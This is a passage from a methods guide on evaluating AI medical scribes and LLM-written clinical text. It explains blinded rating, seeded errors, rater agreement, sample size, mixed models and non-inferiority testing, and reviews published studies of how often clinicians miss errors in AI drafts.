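Rating only three sentences per answer gave similar results to rating six and took about as long as rating the answer as a whole. Sampling sentences works for comparing two systems' average correctness, but not for finding dangerous errors. If one sentence out of eight is wrong, a random sample of three has only a 3 in 8 chance of including it.

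The clinic should therefore have raters check every statement for errors and judge usefulness and domain specificity for the note as a whole.

### Recruiting independent raters

Raters should come from the specialty that will use the notes, have no stake in the product, and not rate their own text. A cardiologist will probably recognise her own note, which defeats the blinding, and she knows what she meant by an ambiguous line. In the CT study by Phadke and colleagues, the radiologists who had written the reports ranked the original impression first more often than other radiologists did.

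Reviewers who took part in the consultation pose a similar problem, because they can fill gaps in the note from memory and the next doctor to read it cannot. In an early test for *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, physicians rated AI notes of conversations that some of them had just acted out.

A rater may not be independent even when the blinding is sound. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) had language models answer 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. One oncologist had written the reference answers. A program marked 78 of the best model's answers as wrong, and the same oncologist reviewed them with the patient records but without the reference answers. The oncologist judged that 48 had clinically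 significant errors, 15 had minor errors and 15 were correct. The paper therefore reports clinically significant errors in 2.9% of the model's answers.

Hiding the reference answers stopped the oncologist from copying them, but someone who misreads a pathology report once may misread it the same way again. When the oncologist answered the questions again after two months, 87.4% of the answers matched. The researchers dropped the questions whose answers differed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones and made the models look more accurate.

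The review also covered few of the answers that the program had passed. Apart from 38 pairs in which rewording the question had changed whether the answer was right, the oncologist saw only answers marked as wrong, and may have known this. A second oncologist should have reviewed the answers marked as wrong, mixed with a random sample of passed answers. Even if a random sample of 100 passed answers contained no serious errors, the full set of 1,586 could still contain about 47, which would double the reported rate.

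### Seeded errors

If reviewers report few errors, the notes may be good, or the reviewers may have read them carelessly. Evaluators can help distinguish the two by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in some of the texts.

The clinic would start with notes that two clinicians have checked and corrected. It would then introduce one error into some of them, such as replacing 80 mg with 40 mg, deleting the penicillin allergy or adding "crackles at both lung bases". Both the scribe's and the cardiologists' notes should contain these errors, or raters may learn to associate errors with one kind of author. The other checked notes should stay unchanged to show how often raters report errors that are not there. None of these notes count towards the product's result.

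Suppose the panel finds 14 of 20 seeded errors and reports 35 genuine errors in the other notes. If it also finds 70% of genuine errors, the true number is about 35 / 0.7 = 50. This estimate is rough because finding 14 of 20 is compatible with a detection rate from 46% to 88%, which would put the true number between 40 and 77. If the panel found nine of ten seeded wrong doses but only five of ten seeded omissions, each kind of error needs its own correction.

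Seeding errors to test reviewers works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the genuine ones. An obvious error, such as an absurd dose, would make the panel look more careful than it is. The developers of PDSQI-9 similarly told models to make mistakes, but this did not give them a fixed list of errors to check the raters against.

When clinicians judge errors that someone else has flagged, evaluators should also include some flags they know are wrong. This would have made the clinicians' checks in the audit of three commercial scribes more informative.

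### The pilot and the analysis plan

A pilot needs only two or three raters and about ten cases, which the team then leaves out of the main review. It shows how long each note takes to rate and which instructions raters interpret differently. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilots and asked physicians whose ratings differed widely from the others' to explain them. The team should revise the instructions without knowing which texts came from the product. Otherwise, it may keep revising them until the product does well.

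Before the main review, the team writes and dates an analysis plan. The plan repeats the question and pass mark and gives the number of cases and raters, the subgroups to examine (such as patients with interpreters), and the methods for combining ratings and handling missing ones. It also sets a rule for counting failed recordings, because leaving out visits for which the scribe produced no note would make the scribe look better than it is. Someone outside the analysis should keep the list of who wrote each note until the results are final.

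McKinney and colleagues suggest using reporting checklists during setup as well as when writing up. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in medicine, and FLAIR covers those in radiology. The checklists help a team notice missing details, such as the model version, while it can still record them.

### Appraising the Veterans study

The Veterans study, by Reddy and colleagues, is a good design on which to practise these checks. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 blinded raters scored them. Federal Practitioner reports that each case had three human notes, 11 AI notes and six raters. Three writers per case would make 15 clinicians, and the accounts do not explain the other three. EMJ's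 *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives these scores, out of 50:

| Visit | Recording conditions | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | Masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| Pharmacy appointment | Accented speech | Higher, not significantly | |
| New patient | Accented speech | Higher, not significantly | |

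The design's strengths are that clinicians and scribes worked from the same recordings, raters did not know who had written each note, and the evaluation did not come from a vendor. The same six raters also scored all the notes in a case, so a strict rater would have marked down both kinds of note.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only five conversations, even though it has 420 scores if each note received six. Human-written notes scored higher for all five, but if the two kinds of note were equally good, one kind or the other would still do so by chance about one time in 16.

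The widest gap, in the back pain visit, is the hardest to explain because only that visit had background noise. Either the noise or something else about the visit could have caused the low AI score. Comparing visits is also risky because, with thirty raters and six per case, each visit appears to have had its own group of raters, and some groups may have been stricter. The researchers could have tested the effect of noise by playing the same visit to the scribes with and without it.

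The AI score of 20.3 is an average across 11 scribes, on a form where the lowest possible total is 10. It could mean that all the scribes wrote poor notes, or that several failed almost completely while others did well. The researchers said their contracts prevented them from interpreting results for individual vendors, so a hospital cannot use the study to choose a product.

The accounts do not mention any test of whether raters could recognise the AI notes, and a rater who read 14 notes of one visit would have had many chances to notice a shared style. The quality scores also do not show how many notes contained a dangerous error. The study is good evidence that unedited AI notes were worse than careful human notes of these recordings. To find out whether a particular scribe would make its own records less safe, a clinic would need to review that scribe's notes of its own visits.

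## Analysing ratings from a small panel

In the blinded review at Mr Hale's clinic, the same few cardiologists rated all the notes, and several ratings concern the same visit. The ratings are therefore not independent, but most standard tests assume they are. An analysis that ignores this makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose two cardiologists each check 100 notes for critical errors. Both pass 90 of the notes, and each flags five that the other passed. They gave the same verdict on 90 notes, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two raters who flag very few notes will agree on most of them even if they choose the notes at random. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the same formula:

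> coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement coefficients differ in how they define chance agreement. For kappa, it is how often the raters would agree if each flagged notes at random at their own usual rate. Each cardiologist passes 95% of notes and flags 5%, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Observed agreement is 0.900, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

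For AC1 with two categories, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of notes that the raters flag. Here π is 0.05, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095) / 0.905, or 0.89. The formula assumes that raters guess only when a note is hard to classify, so if nearly all the verdicts are the same, few notes were hard.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all 200 verdicts were shuffled among the notes. Here that is 1 − 10% / 9.55%, or −0.05. Alpha is popular because it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with ratings on a scale.

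A second pair of raters, who flag about half of their notes, shows how much the coefficients depend on how common errors are:

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag the note | 0 | 45 |
| Neither flags it | 90 | 45 |
| Only one flags it | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

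Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call kappa's fall a paradox and point to the advantages of AC1. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, a study of risk assessments in secure youth care, used Gwet's coefficient on the grounds that kappa and alpha underestimate agreement when a finding is very rare or very common.

For an error check, though, the low kappa is informative because the two cardiologists never flagged the same note. The AC1 of 0.89 mostly reflects the 90 notes that both passed. It would be a fair summary if the clinic only wanted to know how often two raters give a note the same verdict. Evaluators should publish the counts in the first three rows of the table, since readers can calculate any of the coefficients from them if the single flags are split by rater.

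The choice of coefficient can also change the label a study gives its agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians who diagnosed a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. A widely used scale labels the first "moderate" and the second "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale was made for kappa and does not suit AC1.

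Kappa is undefined if every verdict is the same. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians with LLM judges on whether AI-written case reports contained hallucinations. In all 30 comparisons, both the clinician and the judge passed the report. Observed agreement and expected chance agreement were both 100%, so kappa was zero divided by zero. The comparison doesn't show whether the judges would recognise a hallucination that a clinician had found.

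An agreement coefficient measures only whether raters agree, so it cannot show that they are right. If the cardiologists had no transcripts, all 90 notes that they both passed could omit an allergy. If the ten flagged notes contained real errors, each cardiologist missed at least half of the errors in the set. Researchers can test whether raters find mistakes by seeding the notes with known errors.

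### How many judgements a preference needs

McKinney and colleagues recommend calculating the number of cases before the study starts, based on the smallest difference that would matter clinically. Suppose the clinic would care if cardiologists preferred the scribe's note to a colleague's in 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. It wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting that preference if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements is:

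> n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 194

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a smaller preference takes far more judgements, about 780 for a true rate of 55%.

Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had 21 emergency physicians compare one-sentence patient summaries by GPT-4o with those by the original doctors. In 99 cases, they chose GPT-4o's summary 50 times and the doctor's 38 times, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred GPT-4o's summary 56.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%). If the true preference was 60%, a study with 88 decided comparisons had slightly less than an even chance of detecting that preference.

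*DistillNote* (2025) had two doctors compare ways of summarising 18 admission notes. With 18 independent comparisons, one method has to win at least 14 to reach significance. A method that clinicians truly prefer 60% of the time would win 14 or more in only about 9% of such studies.

The figure of 194 also assumes that the judgements are independent. If three cardiologists judge the same pair of notes, they will often choose the same one for the same reason, so the second and third judgements add less information than the first. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of judgements needed:

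> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per case and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same case. With three raters and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. The clinic needs 194 × 1.8, or about 350 judgements, which means 117 cases with three raters each. With one rater per case, it would need fewer judgements (194) but more cases (also 194). Using three raters per case makes sense when cases are scarce, or when the clinic also wants to measure agreement.

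Even a small correlation between judgements of the same case can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each case has many judgements. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of whether medical chatbots yield to users' false claims, describes a plan for people to check 480 verdicts by an LLM judge, 48 on each of ten medical questions. At a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35, so the 480 verdicts are equivalent to about 143 independent ones.

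A clinic that can't have every case rated several times can do this for a subset. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians rated 5,666 visits, and about a quarter of these were each rated by two physicians. The visits rated twice are enough to estimate agreement, and rating the rest only once allows more visits to be covered.

### What more cases cannot fix

The design effect allows for ratings that share a case, but ratings also share a rater. Suppose clinicians prefer the scribe's notes 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between clinicians. One might choose the scribe's note 50% of the time and another 70%, however many notes they read. If the clinic recruits three clinicians, their average will typically differ from 60% by 10 / √3, or about 6 points. This standard error comes from the choice of raters, so it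 would stay at 6 points even if each rater judged 10,000 pairs.

The clinic has 117 cases with three ratings each, which gives a standard error of about 3.6 points from the cases and judgements alone. The table adds the error from the choice of raters for panels of different sizes, assuming the total stays at 351 judgements.

| Clinicians on the panel | Standard error from the choice of raters | Total standard error | Approximate chance of detecting a true 60% preference |
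|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 points | 6.8 points | 30% |
| 6 | 4.1 points | 5.4 points | 45% |
| 12 | 2.9 points | 4.6 points | 60% |
| 30 | 1.8 points | 4.0 points | 70% |

The study planned for 80% power has about 30% with three raters. In practice it has even less, because three raters are too few to estimate how much clinicians differ. Recruiting 12 cardiologists to judge about 29 pairs each takes no more total rating time than having three judge 117 each, and it doubles the chance of detecting the preference.

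The error from choosing raters matters only if the clinic wants to draw conclusions about clinicians in general. If its three cardiologists are the only people who will ever use the notes, their average rating is what the clinic needs to know, and this error doesn't arise. A vendor that cites the same three people as evidence of what cardiologists prefer has to account for it in the margin of error.

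In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how results change when an analysis ignores the fact that the same people rated many items. They repeatedly sampled from three large sets of ratings of non-medical text, such as chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, and simulated comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value (how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large) was 0.045 when they kept track of who had rated each item and 0.019 when they treated each item's raters as a new group. In a set of social media comments rated in batches, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for some measures from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues recommend using more raters per item.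 Their raters were members of the public, so the exact figures may not apply to physicians.

### A model with raters and cases

A mixed model handles shared raters and shared cases together. For scores on a scale, the basic version is:

> score = μ + β × AI + u(rater) + v(case) + e

AI is 1 for the scribe's notes and 0 for the cardiologists', so μ is the average score of a cardiologist's note and β is the difference the clinic wants to estimate between the scribe's average and the cardiologists'. u(rater) is how generous each rater is, v(case) is how easy each visit is to write up well, and e is whatever remains. The rater and case effects are "crossed", meaning each rater sees many cases and each case may have several raters. The software estimates how much raters and cases vary and widens the confidence interval for β where necessary. If raters choose between two notes instead of scoring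 them, the same terms can go into a logistic model, or a Bradley–Terry model if there are several systems.

Golchini and colleagues used a model of this kind. Their physicians differed in how generously they scored, with a standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.80 on a five-point scale. That is about as large as the biggest difference between the two kinds of summary, which was for accuracy, where GPT-4o's summaries scored 0.78 points higher (confidence interval 0.50 to 1.06). Each physician scored both summaries of a case, so harshness did not distort the difference. But only one physician saw each case, so the study can't measure agreement between physicians or separate a case's difficulty from the physician's dislike of it.

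The basic model has a weakness that is easy to miss. It allows raters to be strict or generous, but assumes that they all see the same advantage in the AI notes. The 10-point spread in the earlier example is a different kind of variation, because some clinicians like the scribe's notes more than others do. To include it, the model needs another term:

> score = μ + [β + w(rater)] × AI + u(rater) + v(case) + e

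Here w(rater) is how far each rater's view of the AI notes differs from the average. Leaving it out can make the confidence interval much too narrow. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages. Replies from a hospital-managed system using GPT-4.1 scored 1.33 points higher than those from the records company Epic, with an interval from 1.18 to 1.47. If the size of this advantage varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of half a point, having only six of them would by itself give an interval of at least 0.4 points either way. The GPT-4.1 replies would still be ahead, but the published interval is too narrow for a panel of six.

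Several studies check their statistical model with a simpler analysis. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on diabetes advice, averaged the three raters' scores for each answer and compared the averages in pairs. This guards against some mistakes in the model's assumptions, such as scores that don't follow a bell curve. But averaging hides whether one of the three raters produced most of the difference.

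Averaging also raises reliability, as it did for the PDSQI-9 form. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) gives a formula in which the variance due to raters and the leftover variance are both divided by the number of raters, k:

> reliability = case variance / [case variance + (rater variance + leftover variance) / k]

If the variances are 0.3 for cases, 0.5 for raters and 0.5 for the residual, the reliability is 0.23 for one rater and 0.60 for the average of five raters. Researchers have to state which figure they are reporting.

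### One strict rater

With a small panel, one person can determine the result. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, choose which specialty should handle each of a patient's diagnoses. They planned to use these labels as the correct answers in a larger test, so they first asked four clinicians to check them, each reviewing 200 patients.

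| Clinician | Patients | Labels rated fully correct | Labels rated wrong | Average error rate without this clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 200 | 93.8% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 2 | First 200 | 82.1% | 9.15% | 0.7% |
| 3 | Second 200 | 81.9% | 1.02% | 3.4% |
| 4 | Second 200 | 68.9% | 1.02% | 3.4% |

Gaber and colleagues report an overall error rate of 2.63% and call it exceptionally low. The last column is a leave-one-out check, which recalculates the average without each rater in turn. Without clinician 2, the average falls to 0.68%, about a quarter of its former value. Differences in case difficulty can't explain the gap, because clinician 1 reviewed the same patients and found no errors.

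A rater's strictness also depends on the question. Clinician 4 rated far fewer labels fully correct than clinician 3, who saw the same patients, but did not rate more of them wrong. A single strictness adjustment for each rater would not capture this.

The check shows that the result is fragile, but it does not show which clinician is right. Gaber and colleagues suggest that clinician 2 was more stringent, which is plausible. Clinician 2 may also have been the only one who read every label carefully. Dropping clinician 2's ratings would be a mistake, particularly in a search for errors, where the person who finds the most may be the best reviewer. It would be better to give a fifth clinician the labels that clinician 2 rejected, mixed with some that everyone accepted, without revealing which are which.

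Leaving out one rater can also show that an overall preference comes from one person. Suppose three cardiologists each judge 60 pairs and choose the scribe's note 48, 30 and 30 times. Together they chose it in 108 of 180 pairs, or 60%, and a test that treats the judgements as independent gives a p-value below 0.01. Without the first cardiologist, the rate is 50%. A test that treats each cardiologist's rate (80%, 50% and 50%) as one observation gives a p-value of 0.42. The fair conclusion is that one cardiologist likes the scribe's notes and two have no preference.

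### When nobody finds a harmful text

Dangerous errors are rare, so a small review may find none. As with error-free notes, the chance of finding none among n independent texts is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the true rate of harmful texts. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

> upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Texts reviewed, none harmful | Harmful texts could still be as common as |
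|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) put 20 common questions about high blood pressure in pregnancy to five models. An obstetrician scored all 100 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or less meant the answer contained a factual error, and 2 or less meant the error could cause harm. Nineteen answers had errors, but none scored 2 or less, so the paper reports a harmful-error rate of 0.0%.

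Finding no harmful answers among 100 gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of harmful answers, but that limit applies to a mix of five models that no patient would use. A hospital that wants to offer one of them has only 20 answers to go on, so up to 14% of that model's answers could be harmful. The models also differed in error rate, since 18 of the 19 answers with errors came from Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan. Every model answered the same 20 questions, so the 100 answers cover far fewer topics than 100 separate questions would.

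The upper limit is valid only if the obstetrician recognises every harmful answer. If she or he would have caught only 70% of them, the limit for a single model rises from 14% to 20% (14 / 0.7). Nobody can estimate the actual detection rate, because one person did all the accuracy scoring and the study reports no test with known errors.

Wenxin Yiyan's 0% harmful rate also depends on where the one obstetrician rating safety drew the line. The model's 18 inaccurate answers all scored 3, one point above "potentially misleading". A slightly stricter obstetrician might have scored several of them 2, raising the harmful rate to perhaps 20% or more. Liu and colleagues had two experts rate the answers' general quality and report high agreement between them, but a second rater was needed more for safety.

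### Scores with no room to rise

All 20 of Gemini's answers in that study scored exactly 4 for accuracy. The answers may have been equally good, or the scale may have been too coarse to separate them. A similar problem is the ceiling effect, where most texts get the top score or close to it, so two systems can differ in quality and still get similar scores.

Ceiling effects, where most scores fall near the top of the scale, also lower measured agreement. When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, the answers may differ less from each other than the physicians differ in how they score. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), six Kenyan family physicians, working in pairs, rated answers from clinicians and five models on 11 five-point scales. Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which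 penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It ranged from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers, most of which scored above 4, and from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers, whose scores were lower and generally more spread out.

Falling agreement can be a sign that a product has improved. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) followed an AI note-writer through seven experiments. Rankings of its notes based on clinicians' scoring criteria agreed less in the last three experiments (median Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings) than in the first four (0.47 to 0.57). The paper attributes this partly to better notes, which differed less in quality.

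If most pilot scores are near the top of the scale, the clinic can add harder visits or ask raters to choose between notes instead of scoring them. As with severity grades, it should also publish how many notes received each score.

### Testing many scales at once

A clinic that tests several scales can correct for the higher risk of a chance finding. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest method, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method controls the same risk but can detect more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

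Suppose the clinic tests five scales and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.01 for every scale, so only the first passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the second with 0.0125 and the third with 0.0167, so the first two pass and the third fails. Naming one main measure in advance is better still, because that measure needs no correction.

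Mwaniki and colleagues fitted one model to all 11 scales and argued that this avoided the need to correct for multiple comparisons. A single model can do so if it pulls the estimates for different scales towards each other, which makes extreme results less extreme. Their model did little of this because it treated the differences between scales as fixed effects with broad priors. This hardly matters for their main result, because clinicians averaged 2.86 for following guidelines and the language models at least 4.25, a gap that would survive any correction. It could matter for the much smaller differences between the language models.

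### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

A study may find no difference because none exists or because the study was too small to detect one. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch study, reports a median total score of 14 out of 15 for both kinds of summary (p = 0.34) and concludes that their quality was comparable. But the model's summaries were significantly less complete and significantly more concise, and these differences largely cancelled out in the total.

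The researchers decided in advance to call two summaries equivalent if their totals differed by less than two points. Setting a limit beforehand is good practice, but they used it to sort individual pairs rather than to test the average difference. The limit is also loose, since a summary can lose a point for a missing drug and still count as equivalent.

The trust ratings were different, with the model's summaries 10 percentage points behind. The confidence interval depends on how many cases failed in both versions. It is widest if none did, and even then it runs from about 5 to 15 points. A hospital that would accept a loss of at most five points in trust should conclude that the model's summaries were worse.

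A non-inferiority test builds such a limit into the analysis. The clinic first sets a margin, the largest disadvantage it would accept, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of it. Mr Hale's clinic wanted to rule out a critical error rate more than five percentage points above its cardiologists' rate. Suppose it reviews both notes from each visit, and the study could have either of two sizes:

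| | 100 visits | 600 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error in both notes | 2 | 12 |
| Only in the scribe's note | 7 | 42 |
| Only in the cardiologist's note | 5 | 30 |
| Error rates, scribe and cardiologist | 9% and 7% | 9% and 7% |
| p-value for a difference | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −4.8 to +8.8 points | −0.8 to +4.8 points |
| Does it rule out more than 5 points? | No | Yes |

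Neither study finds a significant difference. The smaller one is compatible with a scribe that makes a critical error in nearly nine more notes out of every 100, so it cannot support a claim that the scribe is as safe as the cardiologists. The larger one can support the narrower claim that the scribe is less than five points worse. For paired notes, the interval comes from the visits where only one note had an error:

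> difference = (b − c) / n, with standard error √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Here b is the number of visits where only the scribe's note had a critical error, c is the number where only the cardiologist's did, and n is the number of visits.

Choosing the margin is a clinical decision. In a clinic with 2,000 visits a year, a margin of five percentage points would allow up to 100 more notes with a critical error each year, and the cardiologists may decide that this is too many. A margin of two points would require a much larger study. The true error rate of the scribe in the table may well be two points higher, in which case it could not pass however large the study was.

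Chu and colleagues describe their AI-written case reports as "on par" with clinicians' reports because the AI reports averaged 7.4 or 7.6 out of 10 for quality, depending on the source material, and the clinicians' reports averaged 7.5. These averages are encouraging, but they don't establish parity, because the study had only 30 cases and no equivalence margin or confidence interval.

Their test of whether clinicians could recognise the AI reports has a similar problem. Each of 32 clinicians judged five pairs, and 26 of them picked out the AI report in three pairs or fewer. Chu and colleagues conclude that most clinicians did not consistently identify it. As the paper acknowledges, guessing would give the same result. But if clinicians could recognise the AI report 60% of the time, about 21 of the 32 would still do so in three pairs or fewer. The share of correct judgements among all 160,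 with an interval that allows for each clinician making five of them, would have shown how much recognition the study could rule out.

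## What happens when clinicians use the text in care

Blinded reviews test drafts, but a clinician edits and signs each draft before it enters the record. The cardiologist at Mr Hale's clinic knows that software wrote her draft. She has two minutes before the next patient, nobody has asked her to look for errors, and the last 50 drafts may all have been fine. Unlike a review panel, though, she was in the room and may remember what Mr Hale said. Researchers can measure how well doctors catch errors by planting some in drafts and counting how many the doctors correct.

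### How many planted errors doctors catch

Biro and colleagues, who audited two commercial scribes, also tested how well doctors check drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites near Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

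- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed any given error, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of the four errors. Only one doctor corrected all four. The errors were therefore about equally hard to catch, which is surprising because a misspelling is visible in the draft, while recognising ketoacidosis means reconsidering the child's symptoms.

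Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least another 20% edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit does not show that the clinician checked the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have made fewer errors in replies they wrote themselves. The simulation could have made them more careful, because they knew they were in a study, or less careful, because no real patient could come to harm. Drafts with errors may also be rarer in practice than the four in 18 used here, and the researchers suggest that doctors pay less attention when most drafts are correct.

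If clinicians miss more errors as they come to trust a product, a better product may improve the record less than a blinded review suggests. Suppose scribe X makes a serious error in 10% of its drafts and clinicians miss half of these, so 5% of signed notes contain one. Scribe Y makes a serious error in 6% of its drafts, but clinicians have come to trust it and miss 85% of them, so about 5% of its signed notes also contain one. A review of unedited drafts, like the Veterans study, would rank Y well ahead of X.

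Clinicians' stories about scribe errors are a poor guide to the errors they miss. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a clinic using a Dutch-language scribe, describes how the scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". These errors are so absurd that almost any reader would notice them, but a mistaken furosemide dose of 40 mg would be easier to miss because it looks normal.

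Without planting errors in real records, a hospital can measure how often its clinicians miss errors in drafts. Reviewers take a random sample of visits and compare the recording, the draft and the signed note. They count the errors that the clinician corrected, left in or added. This takes longer than reviewing drafts alone, but it measures the errors in the signed note, which is what the next doctor will read.

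Careful checking also uses up some of the time the software saves. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* observed or interviewed 17 family doctors, who spent "nontrivial time" tidying the scribe's output before filing it. Some clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* found that editing cancelled out the time saved.

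### What trials of scribes have measured

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or work as usual for two months. The table gives changes relative to the doctors without a scribe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
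|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z score for burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

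Both groups of scribe users reported feeling somewhat better, though for Nabla the intervals for two of the three wellbeing measures narrowly include no change. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, describes both reductions in task load as significant, which overstates the result for Nabla. The doctors also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

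The doctors used a five-point scale to rate how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla, which Lukac and colleagues describe as "occasionally". These survey ratings cannot be converted into an error rate, and they cover only the inaccuracies that doctors noticed.

The trial recorded one mild adverse event, and doctors used the scribes in about 15,250 visits, judging by the usage figures. The adverse event count may miss delayed harm. A missing penicillin allergy might do no harm until the patient needs an antibiotic years later, and even then somebody would have to trace the harm back to the note.

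A second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, included 66 clinicians, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360, a medical news site, reports that the AI scribe reduced exhaustion and that its notes averaged 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 on the items of PDSQI-9, the form for AI summaries described earlier. It concludes that scribes may help clinicians without making notes less accurate. High averages are weak evidence about accuracy, since they can hide a few dangerous errors.

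Larger studies without randomisation have mostly measured time and wellbeing. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Scribe users saved about 13 to 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled work, but the study did not assess note quality or patient outcomes, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026). In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study had no control group, so it cannot separate the scribe's effect from the effects of other changes that month.

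A hospital study from September 2026 did include note quality. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarises it as a before-and-after comparison across several sites and professions, which also covered documentation time and the experience of clinicians and patients. It concludes that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. The two sets of notes come from different visits, so a change in quality could reflect easier cases or different staff. A blinded review of two notes from the same visit avoids this problem but cannot measure the effect on a working ward.

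### The 12% figure from Mount Sinai

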